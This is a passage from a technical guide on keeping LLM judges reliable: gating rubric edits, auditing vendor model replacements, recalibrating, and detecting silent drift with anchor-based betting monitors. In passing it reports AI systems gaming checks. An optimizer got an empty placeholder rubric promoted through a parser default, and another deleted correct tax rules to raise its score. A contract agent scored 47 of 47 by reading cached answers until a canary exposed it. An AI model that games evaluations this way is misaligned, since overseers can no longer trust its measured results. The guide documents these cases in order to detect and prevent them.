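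At 95% confidence, an edit that introduces no new errors would have to be tested on at least 36 previously correct decisions to meet the 8% limit, since $0.92^{36} \approx 0.05$. The actual requirement is higher because the gate checks several bounds at once. On student essays, 3.2% of previously correct decisions had become wrong by the end with this gate, compared with 7.8% with a gate that used the measured rates without confidence bounds. However, weighted kappa was 0.9 points lower on a 100-point scale. The edits that the system selected reportedly corrected only 16.2% of their target errors on average, which is hard to reconcile with the 80% threshold.

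Pu and colleagues also give an example of an edit that had opposite effects in different rubrics. It raised accuracy from 27.4% to 33.6% when added after one earlier edit, but lowered it from 28.6% to 25.4% when added after a different one. If two people edit the refund judge in the same week and each edit passes its own test, the shop still has to test them together.

A rewritten rubric can also get worse on just one kind of case. After Opus's two reviews of the label-taught rubric, the rubric still caught 85% to 88% of all flawed reports, but its catch rate for unanticipated omissions had fallen to between 8% and 25%. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) studied this problem in prompts for arithmetic and geometry tasks. Under rules that checked only the average score, at least one of six task types fell more than 20 points below its starting score in 13 of 30 runs. Each time, the average was above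 its starting level. All these losses had disappeared by the final prompt, so a team that checked only that version would have missed them.

When the gate also compared each task type's score with its starting score or its best so far, none of 30 runs had such a loss. Comparing only with the current version also prevented losses in 15 runs, but those runs accepted only about four edits each. In longer simulations where improving some tasks often harmed others, a task type had such a loss in 20% to 58% of runs under that rule, compared with under 1% when the gate used the starting or best score. For a rubric, kinds of flaw would replace task types, and the gate would set a limit for each.

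Automated edits often fix one failure but cause another. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) reports on 383 rules that AI agents proposed for themselves and the system rejected based on a replay of past cases. Of these, 211 fixed the failure that prompted them but broke behavior the system was supposed to protect.

### Rules that a model cannot overrule

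Even a gate with sound acceptance criteria can fail if the code around it is faulty. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an optimizer that replaced a code-quality judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any scores, and the parser silently filled in a 3 for each missing score. Those 3s happened to be closer to the reference scores than the original judge's 4s and 5s, so the mean absolute error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the selection rule promoted the empty rubric. A person found the problem during an audit.

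Wahi's response was PROCTOR, a system that mostly improves the prompts of agents that review contracts. One model diagnoses failures and another drafts a small patch. Ordinary code then checks that the patch adds at most one example, normally makes no more than two edits, contains no instruction to read files or run commands, and leaves the output format intact. Next, a model called the Teacher reviews the patch's text. If $M$ is the result of the code checks, $T$ the Teacher's verdict and $R$ the measured pass rate, the system applies patch $p$ to prompt $S$ only if

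$$M(p) = 1 \text{ and } T(p) = 1$$

and keeps it only if

$$R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S)$$

where $S \oplus p$ is the patched prompt. The Teacher can reject a patch that the code allows, but it cannot approve one that the code rejects.

In about 50 rounds on ten test suites, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals. Six were patches that passed the code checks and the Teacher's review but lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Reading a patch was evidently a poor way to predict its effect. The total is loose because it includes the placeholder rubric, which Wahi says a person caught after its promotion. The study also had no comparison run without the guardrails, and most suites had fewer than 20 cases.

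Wahi also tried to improve the code-quality judge. Four rounds of changes to its instructions lowered exact agreement with the reference scores from 46.3% to 42.6%. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score then raised agreement to 51.9%. Wahi concludes that constraining the output's structure works better than adding advice to the rubric. This is plausible, but the gain is five more matches out of 54 code directories, and a model supplied the reference scores for 39 of those directories.

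A rubric gate could easily copy one of PROCTOR's safeguards. Wahi plants a *canary*, a test case whose expected answer no honest analysis could produce. An early version of one contract agent scored 47 out of 47 because it had found the answers in a cached file, and its match on the canary exposed this. Without access to the file, it scored 68.1%. If a rewritten rubric matches every label in a suite that contains a deliberately wrong one, whoever wrote the rubric has probably seen the labels.

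None of these safeguards protects against labels that are wrong by accident. In another of Wahi's cases, a data-loading bug labeled contracts with missing tax clauses as compliant. The agent's correct warnings then counted as errors, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from its prompt to improve the score. A regression gate using those labels would have accepted the deletion, and a Shapley gate would have attributed the errors to a check that was working correctly.

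## What should happen when the judge's underlying model is replaced?

Most teams write their own rubric but use a vendor's model to apply it, and vendors regularly retire old models. Replacing the model doesn't change the prompt, so a reviewer has no edit to read, and the team can only learn what has changed from the scores. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which helped popularize LLM judges, noted that if the judge model changes, scores for single answers are likely to fluctuate more than comparisons between two answers.

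### Three replacements with different results

Zhang and Yang tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. They replaced each of three open-weight models with its successor from the same family. They fixed the exact version of every model and kept the prompt, sampling settings and material the same, so any difference beyond ordinary noise had to come from the change of model.

The study used 348 research proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions, with soundness ratings from human reviewers. Forty-eight served as anchors: 12 sound proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 ordinary ones. The other 300 formed a pool that stood in for the work a judge would do after release. The study had six stages, and the researchers locked the prompts and analysis code for each stage before generating any of its scores.

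In the table, SD (standard deviation) measures how widely the scores spread. Separation is the gap between the average scores of sound and flawed anchors.

| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on anchors | 0.31 SD more lenient | 0.30 SD stricter | 0.65 SD more lenient |
| Shift on pool | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.11 SD stricter | 0.45 SD more lenient |
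| Separation, in SD | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Pairs with equal scores | 18% | 26% | 86% |
| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |

The new Qwen was about half a point more lenient, which is enough to refute the assumption. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) also found shifts in both directions, using 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, marked from 0 to 1,000. All five version changes it tested shifted the average mark, by between 19 and 133 points. Claude Sonnet became 45 points more lenient between versions 4 and 4.5, then 133 points stricter in version 4.6, so a team can't predict the next shift from the last one.

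Gemma's average score on the pool changed little because two larger shifts partly offset each other. The new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 SD more lenient on the third they had rated highest. This was probably an improvement, since the new version's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five models.

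The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score. Its replies parsed correctly, and it wrote specific reasons for each proposal. When asked only to list defects, it found slightly more in flawed proposals than in sound ones, so the fault lay in turning its assessment into a number. Changing the temperature made almost no difference. Rewording the prompt raised the spread of scores from 0.31 to 0.53 points, still well below the old version's 0.94.

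When a judge scores the same pool twice, its top 30% changes even if the model hasn't, so the changes after a replacement need a baseline. On rescoring, the old Qwen and Gemma each changed 24% of their selections, and the old Mistral changed 38%. Compared with the average rescoring change for each model's two versions, replacement added 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. The 59% for Mistral is the least reliable figure in the table, because so many scores are equal that the tie-breaking rule picks much of the new selection. A later analysis in the same paper puts the total change for the three replacements at 34% to 52%.

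The new versions might also have scored differently because they knew more about the topics. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal. The gap shrank by only 0.06 SD, and irrelevant facts reduced it at least as much. Adding background to the prompt is therefore unlikely to restore the old judge's scoring.

### What recalibration can repair

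Zhang and Yang describe the score that judge version $v$ gives to item $x$ as

$$s_v(x) = g_v(w_v \cdot z(x) + b_v)$$

Here $z(x)$ lists the model's assessments of the item on each criterion, such as soundness and novelty. The weights $w_v$ set how much each criterion counts, $b_v$ is a constant, and $g_v$ converts the total into a score on the scale. A new model can change each of these:

- **Moved origin:** $b_v$ changes, so every total rises or falls by the same amount.
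- **Changed order:** the balance among the weights in $w_v$ changes, so some items overtake others.
- **Lost resolution:** $g_v$ flattens, so different totals receive the same score.

Suppose the refund shop scored answers from 1 to 10 and passed those that scored 6 or higher. The old judge gives accuracy and clarity equal weight. Each of the last three columns shows a new judge with one of the three faults.

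| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Old judge | Moved origin | Changed order | Lost resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 4 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| E | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Average | | | 6.2 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

*Recalibration* means applying one conversion rule to every score. If the new model scores every item 2 points lower than the old one did, adding 2 to each score restores all the old scores and verdicts.

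The judge with the changed order counts accuracy twice as much as clarity. Its average is almost the same as the old one, but C now fails and B has overtaken D. A rule to restore the old scores would have to turn B's 7 into a 6 and D's 6 into a 7, so a higher new score would mean a lower old one. Converting the old scores to the new scale doesn't work either, because B and C both had a 6 and now get a 7 and a 5. The shop may well prefer the new order, since C is clear but inaccurate. If so, it should adopt the new judge and use it to rescore any old answers that still matter.

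If the new judge gives every answer 7.0, subtracting 0.8 restores the average but leaves every answer at 6.2. All five answers then pass, including A, and no rule based on the scores can separate them.

Real replacements combine these faults. Zhang and Yang fitted a straight-line conversion on 24 anchors and required it to explain at least two-thirds of the average gap on other proposals. The conversion missed that requirement for both Qwen and Gemma. The old Gemma had scored all its anchors between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to determine the slope. With 80 proposals drawn at random from the pool, the conversion met the requirement in 77% of trials for Qwen and 23% for Gemma.

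Even a line fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8% of the variation in the gap across proposals. For Qwen, much of this variation was probably noise, since the gaps for individual proposals correlated at only 0.25 when the researchers scored the pool again. The correlation for Gemma was 0.81, so most of its variation was real. Recalibration is therefore a reasonable way to correct the new Qwen's average, but not to correct the new Gemma.

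A judge can still make many errors after recalibration. On Sunkavalli's essays, with a pass mark of 600, the most severe low-cost judge gave the wrong result for 57% of essays. Correcting its average score with 100 human-scored essays reduced this to 26%, but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16% of all essays. A team that tracked only wrongful failures would therefore overestimate the benefit.

### An audit before release

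Zhang and Yang propose that a team run an audit of about 200 calls before the new judge scores anything important. The old and new judges each score the same anchors several times. The team then asks three questions in order, because the later ones are meaningless if the judge has collapsed.

| Question | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the judge lost resolution? | More than half of the scores are the same, or separation is below 0.30 SD | Withhold the new judge |
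| Has the order changed? | The two versions' rankings agree less than each version's do when it scores the anchors again | Rescore with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Has the origin moved? | More than 10% of anchors cross the pass mark | Recalibrate on the anchors |

The share of equal scores is a more reliable signal of resolution than the separation test. When the anchors were resampled, that test flagged the collapsed Mistral only 51% of the time.

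The order trigger is too sensitive as written because it has no margin, so even the smallest drop in ranking agreement sets it off. Zhang and Yang measure agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. For Qwen, tau was 0.65 between versions and 0.72 to 0.78 when one version scored the anchors again. Read literally, the trigger would therefore require rescoring, although they treat Qwen mainly as a case for recalibration. A team could instead decide in advance how large a drop it will tolerate, as in a non-inferiority test.

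After fixing the thresholds, Zhang and Yang tried the audit on two pairs of commercial models, using 288 calls for each. They applied only the separation and pass-mark tests, so they didn't test the order trigger.

GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors. Separation stayed high, at 3.11, but 12.5% of anchors crossed the pass mark, so the audit result was to recalibrate. When the researchers had both models score 220 proposals from the pool, the shift was 0.73 SD and 33% of proposals crossed the pass mark. Recalibration reduced that share to 19%. It could not change which proposals ranked in the top 30%, because applying the same increasing function to every score preserves their order.

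In the second test, DeepSeek's "pro" model was 0.42 SD more lenient than its "flash" model, and separation improved. Nearly 17% of anchors crossed the pass mark, so the audit again called for recalibration. The researchers did not check this result on the pool.

These tests are encouraging but narrow. Both pairs kept their resolution, so neither test could show whether the audit would catch a collapse in an unfamiliar model. The researchers set the thresholds by convention and formalized them after seeing data from the first three replacements. The GPT result was also close to the limit. It was 12.5%, or 6 of 48 anchors, and 4 would not have triggered recalibration. Zhang and Yang advise checking such cases on a larger pool. They found that about 24 anchors were enough for judges that kept their resolution, if the set deliberately included both sound and flawed items.

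An audit is also valid only for the kind of material it uses. On 48 code-review tasks, the new Mistral was 0.79 SD more lenient than the old one but did not collapse, and Qwen showed no clear shift. A company that uses one model to judge both refund answers and marketing copy needs separate anchors for each.

When a model is retired, a team may also switch to another vendor, which is usually more disruptive. Across 12 pairings of models from different families, Zhang and Yang found average shifts of up to 1.6 SD, and up to 59% of proposals crossed the pass mark. They have not validated the audit for such switches in real use.

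Before any of these questions, a team should check that its code can read the new model's replies, which may be formatted differently from the old model's. Yang and colleagues ran debates between pairs of judges, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 points between the first round and the final verdict. They could not tell how much of the rise came from the debate, because their code counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and did not record how often that happened. A team should therefore log unreadable replies for each version of the model.

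### Why some judges barely change

These results seem to conflict with those of Asgari and colleagues, who found that switching the judge model made little difference. But they compared three models of the same generation from one vendor and gave them specific yes/no checks. Zhang and Yang compared successive model versions that gave an overall score, and they also looked at rankings.

Yes/no checks limit how much a new model can change the result. It can answer an individual check differently, but it can't give accuracy more weight than clarity, because code combines the answers. On a general 1 to 5 scale, the same three models disagreed widely, as Zhang and Yang's results would suggest.

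The flaws in Asgari and colleagues' reports were also fairly clear, while the soundness of a research proposal is a matter of judgment. Specific checks should make replacing the model safer, but the refund shop would still need to test the new model, because an upgrade also disrupted MagicSchool's pass-or-fail judge of factual accuracy.

### Newer models and ageing judges

Switching to a newer or larger model doesn't always improve a judge. Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases on four sets of human-labelled judgments. Among 18 comparisons between neighboring models, only two gains remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and both came from replacing the smallest Qwen3 model with the next size up. On one test, this change raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. No MiniMax release was significantly more accurate than the one before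 it, and the latest still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

The MiniMax results are a reason not to expect an improvement from switching models, but they don't show that switching is harmless, because two models with similar accuracy can still give different verdicts on the same cases.

Keeping the old model also has a drawback, at least for judges a team has trained for the job. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three open models to pick the correct one of two answers to difficult math problems. The training answers came from older, weaker models. All three judges were less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models.

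Retraining the judges on the newer models' answers raised their accuracy on those answers by up to 7.6 points. The retrained judges did about as well on the old answers as the judges they replaced. For two of the three models, continuing to train an existing judge gave nearly all the benefit of starting over. If the refund shop trained its judge on answers from last year's chatbot, it should retest the judge when the chatbot's model changes, even if the judge stays the same.

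### Pinning and forced retirement

*Version pinning* means requesting one exact version of a model, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, instead of a general name that the vendor can point to a newer version. Pinning lets a team choose when to switch, but the vendor can still change the software that runs the model, so a pinned judge also needs continuous monitoring.

According to Microsoft's *Model versions*, cloud customers can set a standard deployment to update whenever the default model version changes, to update only when its current version retires, or to never update and stop working at retirement. Stopping is usually the safest option for a judge that feeds a dashboard, because staff will notice missing scores but may not notice scores from a different model. A live filter can't just stop, so its team has to test a replacement before the retirement date.

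Teams may have little time to replace a judge's model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best for many of MagicSchool's judges, from its own platforms on November 30, 2026. MagicSchool had described its recalibration only in September. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host.

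OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring most generally available models. It gave that much notice for GPT-5 and o3, which shut down on December 11, 2026, but only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which shut down on January 14, 2027. GPT-4.1 is the judge for HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. After January 14, most people who run HealthBench will need another judge, and their scores won't be directly comparable with the published ones. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model.

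When a vendor retires a model, it also retires the models fine-tuned from it. A team that fine-tuned a vendor's model as its judge therefore loses that training too. The team can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own servers, but then it has to maintain those servers.

The replacement model may also not support the old judge's settings. Anthropic's newest API version no longer accepts a temperature setting, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 rejected the one that Zhang and Yang tried to use. If a team ran its old judge at temperature 0, the replacement may vary more from run to run.

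### Keeping score histories comparable

The best time to compare two judges is while both still work. The team keeps acting on the old judge's verdicts, and the new judge scores the same answers in the background. The refund shop, for example, could do this for 1,000 answers.

| | New judge passes | New judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge passes | 800 | 20 | 820 |
| Old judge fails | 80 | 100 | 180 |
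| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The pass rate is 82% with the old judge and 88% with the new one. Since the answers are the same, the whole difference comes from the judges.

The shop can now *rebase* its history, which means putting old and new scores on one scale. The simplest way is to subtract 6 points from each new pass rate, so if the new judge passes 90% of answers the next month, the equivalent old rate is about 84%.

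The table also allows a different estimate. The old judge passed 800 of the 880 answers that the new judge passed, or 90.9%, and 20 of the 120 that it failed, or 16.7%. With a new pass rate of 90%, the estimated old rate is

$$0.90 \times 90.9\% + 0.10 \times 16.7\% = 83.5\%$$

The two methods give nearly the same result here. But if a bad release cut the new pass rate to 60%, subtraction would give 54% and the other method 61%. Both assume the relationship between the judges hasn't changed since the overlap, which becomes less likely as the chatbot's answers change.

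Rescoring stored answers avoids this assumption. The new judge grades a sample from each earlier month, using the refund policy that applied at the time, and the shop redraws the whole trend line from its verdicts. This works even if the order has changed, but only if the shop has kept all the inputs the judge needs. The shop should also keep the original scores, because it based past release decisions on them.

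A team can also calibrate each version against human scores. In Sunkavalli's study, unchanged essays appeared to get 133 points worse when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced 4.5. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed this false decline on average, and 95% of simulated deployments came within 13 points of the right answer. That is accurate enough for most trend lines, although scores for individual essays still had large errors.

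Detecting a shift takes fewer items. Scoring 20 essays with both versions revealed each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point shift required about 100 essays. A team should choose the number of items based on the smallest shift that would affect its decisions.

All these comparisons need the old judge's scores, and access to that judge can end early. Partway through Sunkavalli's study, requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began to fail because the provider had restricted it as a legacy model, and it never scored the English essays. A team should have each new judge score the anchors several times when it adopts that judge, and save the results, instead of waiting for a retirement notice.

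## How can a team detect a change in the judge that nobody approved?

An approval process can only stop changes that someone submits to it. It would not have stopped the vendor upgrade that Rohlfs and colleagues describe, which cut MagicSchool's pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day. Taken at face value, the new rate meant that almost nine in ten of the outputs the judge checked contained false claims.

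An 86-point drop at least makes people suspicious. If the upgrade had lowered the pass rate by only six points, staff might well have blamed the product and withdrawn a good release.

### How often models change without notice

A team can easily catch unapproved edits to the parts of the judge it controls. It stores a hash of the prompt, rubric and code with every score, and investigates if the hash changes without an approved edit. This doesn't work for a model that runs on a vendor's servers, because the team can't hash it.

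Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often models served through APIs change. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models. They recorded the log probabilities of the first token, which indicate how likely the model was to start its reply with each possible piece of text. These values vary slightly between identical requests, but a lasting shift in their averages suggests that the model or the software running it has changed.

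They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of 189 endpoints, or roughly one per endpoint every 14 months. No provider confirmed any of them, and two said they could not share details. Thirty-four of the suspected changes involved open-weight models, and none involved the 19 OpenAI endpoints. A team that rents an open-weight judge from a hosting company should therefore not assume that the judge stays the same.

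Hourly checks of this kind cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, do without log probabilities by looking for prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first. At temperature 0, even a tiny change in the model can change which of the two it outputs. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed persistently. One of these changes matched a public changelog, which showed that the host Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. The method works best at the lowest temperature, but some newer models no longer let users set the temperature.

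Both methods give good early warnings, but neither shows whether the judge's verdicts have changed. New graphics chips might trigger a warning without changing any verdict. To find out, the team has to have the judge score something again.

### Three reasons a score can fall

Suppose the refund chatbot's pass rate falls from 84% to 75%. The chatbot may have become worse, the judge may have become stricter, or customers may be asking harder questions. For example, if 80% of questions used to be about late parcels, where 90% of answers pass, and 20% about damaged goods, where 60% pass, the overall rate was 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%. If a bad batch of products then raises damaged goods to half of all questions, the rate falls to 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75% with the same chatbot and the same judge.

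Two checks can separate these causes:

| Cause | Fixed answers, re-scored today | Last month's results, reweighted to today's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Worse chatbot | Same scores as before | Still 84% |
| Stricter judge | Lower scores | Still 84% |
| Harder questions | Same scores as before | 75% |

The reweighting check comes from other kinds of model monitoring. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) applies it to credit models by reweighting older cases to resemble current ones. If the model's performance on the reweighted cases falls to about today's level, the change in borrowers explains most of the decline.

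Reweighting can mislead when a fault in the pipeline has altered the data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports accurate estimates when the population had really changed, but much larger errors when a failed join had changed the model's input (a join combines records from different tables). If the refund judge's pipeline stopped attaching order details, the shop could mistakenly conclude that customers had started asking a new kind of question.

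### Betting against "no change"

The method in *Who Drifted*, by Yitao Li, automates the re-scoring check. It uses a cheap judge on every live answer and a strong judge on a sample, 30% in the main experiments. A quality monitor combines their scores and raises an alarm if the average for any topic and criterion falls more than 0.05 below its normal level, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the strong judge changes, this monitor can raise a false alarm about the product, so Li adds a second monitor that watches only the judge:

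1. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside answers that people have scored, 200 in the main experiments. These are the anchors. The strong judge scores them all, and the team records the average gap between judge and people.
2. After every fifth live answer, the strong judge re-scores one anchor picked at random.
3. The monitor bets that the gap has changed, and the new score decides whether the bet wins.
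4. If the winnings reach a preset level, the anchor alarm goes off.

For a judge's score $y$ and a human score $h$, the rescaled gap is

$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}$$

A gap of 0.5 means that the judge and the person agree, and a lower value means that the judge is harsher. Let $q_0$ be the average gap at the start. The judge doesn't have to agree with people at that point, because the bet is only about whether the gap has moved. A bet that the judge has become harsher changes the winnings $W$ as follows:

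$$W_i = W_{i-1} \times \left[1 + \lambda_i (q_0 - g_i)\right]$$

The stake $\lambda_i$ depends only on earlier scores. A bet that the judge has become more lenient uses $g_i - q_0$ instead.

Suppose $q_0$ is 0.5, the stake stays at 1 and the winnings start at 1. The vendor has just made the judge harsher.

| Anchor | Human score | Judge's new score | Gap $g$ | Multiplier | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
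| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.250 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 1.250 | 1.54 |

The bet loses money on the third anchor because the judge scored it above the human label. At this pace the winnings would reach 100 after about 43 anchors. Li's monitor adjusts its stake as evidence builds up. It typically raised the alarm within 120 live answers, or 24 anchors, in a test with an artificial shift of the same average size, 0.25.

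The winnings count as evidence of a change because the game is fair if the judge has not changed. The average gap is then still $q_0$, so each bet leaves the winnings the same on average, whatever the stake. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever turning 1 into 100 in a fair game is at most 1 in 100, however long the game lasts. Li runs ten games at once, one for each direction on each of five criteria, and accepts a 10% chance of any false alarm. That allows 1% for each game, so the alarm level is 100.

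A single pass-or-fail judge needs only two bets, so the level is 20. Suppose MagicSchool had kept anchors that people had labelled accurate, and the judge's pass rate on them had also dropped from 97% to 11%. With a stake of 1, the alarm would have gone off after about nine anchors.

### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

Running a standard significance test on the latest anchor scores every time a new one arrives adds another chance of a false alarm with each test, just as each edit adds another chance that a gate will approve a bad one. This approach is simpler, and Li describes it as the usual industry practice.

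Successive tests on a rolling window share most of their data, so the risk of a false alarm grows more slowly than with independent tests, but it still grows. In Li's experiments, the repeated test raised a false alarm on 75% of streams with no change. When the judge did change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change. The betting method is *anytime-valid*, which means its error limit holds even if the team looks after every score and stops whenever it likes. It raised false alarms on 3% of the unchanged streams.

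Li also tried an older method, the Page–Hinkley test, after setting its threshold using 60 streams that contained no change. It kept false alarms to 8% but detected a subtle version change in only 8% of runs.

Checking individual anchors by eye is no more reliable. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran an LLM judge that compared two closely matched models, using the same setup, and 21.2% of the results for individual prompts changed, while the overall score moved by only about one point. At that rate, about 42 of 200 anchors would flip with no change in the judge. The rate should be lower for clear-cut cases, but a few flipped verdicts are still very weak evidence that the judge has changed.

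### From two alarms to one verdict

Li's rule combines the alarms using a *guard window*, a number of live answers that the team waits after a quality alarm:

- **None:** neither alarm goes off.
- **Judge:** the anchor alarm goes off, either alone, before the quality alarm, or within the guard window after it.
- **System:** the quality alarm goes off and the guard window passes without an anchor alarm.

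A "system" verdict can result from harder questions as well as from a worse product. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), for example, the accuracy of an unchanged model fell once the researchers began to send it harder prompts. A team that gets a "system" verdict should therefore try the reweighting check before it withdraws a release.

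Li tested the rule on 1,498 chatbot answers with human ratings, then on 1,498 summaries without retuning anything. Each run was a stream of 1,200 items with a change after the first 300. In one test, a newer Gemini model silently replaced the strong judge and was slightly more lenient, by at most 0.07 on average. In the other, Li kept the same model but used a new prompt with instructions to reserve the top mark for flawless work and choose the lower score when in doubt. In half of the strict-prompt runs, the product also got worse.

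| Result | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Silent version change detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Strict prompt attributed to the judge, guard window of 50 | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Strict prompt attributed to the judge, guard window of 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Worse product detected, judge unchanged | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| "Judge" verdict when nothing had changed | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |

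The version change shows that the anchors can detect a small shift, but it is a weak test of attribution because the new judge was more lenient. The quality monitor reacts only to falling scores, so there was little risk of mistaking the change for a decline in the product. The strict prompt is a better test because it lowered the scores that the quality monitor relied on. The method did well on it, but Li replayed stored scores and has not reported catching a change in live use.

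Monitoring cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item, or around 70% with the wider guard window. The anchors account for only 20 percentage points of this, so a team that already uses its strong judge on every item would add about a fifth to its bill. A cheaper setup cost 21% instead of 64%, but it missed most product regressions.

### The race between the alarms

When the judge becomes harsher, both the quality monitor and the anchor monitor move toward their alarm thresholds, and the verdict depends on which alarm goes off first. With only 50 anchors and one re-scoring every 20 answers, the quality alarm usually went off long before the anchor alarm. As a result, the rule attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed.

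Improving the quality monitor can make this worse. As Li increased the strong judge's sampling of live answers, the share of judge changes blamed on the product rose from 3% to 33%, with the anchors unchanged and a guard window of 50. A team that increases its product monitoring therefore has to increase its anchor checks too, or wait longer before accepting a "system" verdict. Waiting doesn't reduce accuracy, but it delays the response to a real regression.

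Detection can be slow for a small operation. The version change took a median of 498 chatbot answers to detect, or about ten days at 50 conversations a day. A team with that volume could re-score the anchors on a schedule instead. Scoring all 200 anchors costs about 31 cents at Li's prices.

Sunkavalli used a simple version of this, scoring the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection, because some vendors can change which model a name refers to. The study also found that tracking the average score works better than tracking agreement with people. With 20 essays, tracking agreement caught the largest version shift 77% of the time, and a change in agreement does not show whether the judge has become stricter or more lenient.

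### What the anchors miss

An average can hide opposite shifts on weak and strong answers, as it did for the new Gemma judge that Zhang and Yang tested. The refund shop could detect such shifts by running separate bets for the anchors that staff had labelled good and those they had labelled flawed. Li's monitor also pools all topics, so it is slow to detect a change that affects only one of them, such as questions about vouchers.

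Anchors can also miss a fault in the code that prepares the judge's input. If the shop stores each anchor as a finished prompt, re-scoring it tests the judge model but skips the code that fetches the policy and the conversation. If the pipeline started to drop tool calls, live scores would fall while anchor scores stayed the same, and a team following the rule would wrongly attribute the drop to the chatbot. Storing the raw records and sending them through the whole live pipeline is safer.

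The labels can go out of date as well, for instance if the shop starts to allow goodwill vouchers. Staff then have to relabel the affected anchors and record a new starting gap. Any other approved change to the judge needs a new starting gap too, or the monitor will keep comparing the judge with a version the team has replaced.

A team needs fresh human labels on a random sample of live answers to see how an unchanged judge performs on new kinds of cases, such as questions about a product launched last week. Frozen anchors can't show this. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a way to combine such audits with LLM scores. The method's error limits depend on the random choice of cases to audit, so they held in simulations even when all the judges were biased in the same direction or failed together on about 8% of the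 cases. Worse judges only made the estimates less precise.

### What to do after an alarm

The team should first pause the decisions that depend on the judge. For a dashboard, a note on the chart is enough. If the team uses the judge to decide on releases, people have to read a sample of answers themselves or postpone the release. The team should also pause any training run that uses the judge. A live filter needs a fallback, such as a pinned earlier model or human review.

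A "judge" verdict doesn't rule out a worse product. When both the judge and the product had changed, Li's rule still returned "judge" in most runs and didn't report that the product had gotten worse. This was by design, because the quality monitor's evidence was no longer reliable. The team should check the product again as soon as it has a judge it trusts.

To find the cause, the team next compares the stored hashes, the vendor's reported model version and the number of unreadable replies from before and after the scores moved. If the model has changed, the team runs the same audit as for a planned replacement to decide whether to recalibrate the judge, re-score with it or withdraw it. If the old model is no longer available, its saved anchor scores are the only basis for comparison.

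The alarm comes after the change begins, typically several hundred answers later in Li's tests of real judge changes. The log of anchor scores shows roughly when the change began, and an hourly check of log probabilities can narrow that to about a day. The team can then re-score the answers judged between the change and the alarm, and review any decisions based on them.

An unapproved change belongs in the change log, with its estimated start, the date someone noticed it, the evidence and the decisions it affected. Keeping the altered judge requires the same approval as if a colleague had proposed the change, because otherwise the vendor's update becomes the team's new standard without anyone deciding that it should.

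## What does human sign-off catch that tests miss?

Sign-off is a named person's recorded approval, which a team requires before a change takes effect. The main argument for it is that a test suite can only measure a judge against the standard people had in mind when they labelled the cases. The results can show that a new judge departs from that standard, but not whether the departure is right.

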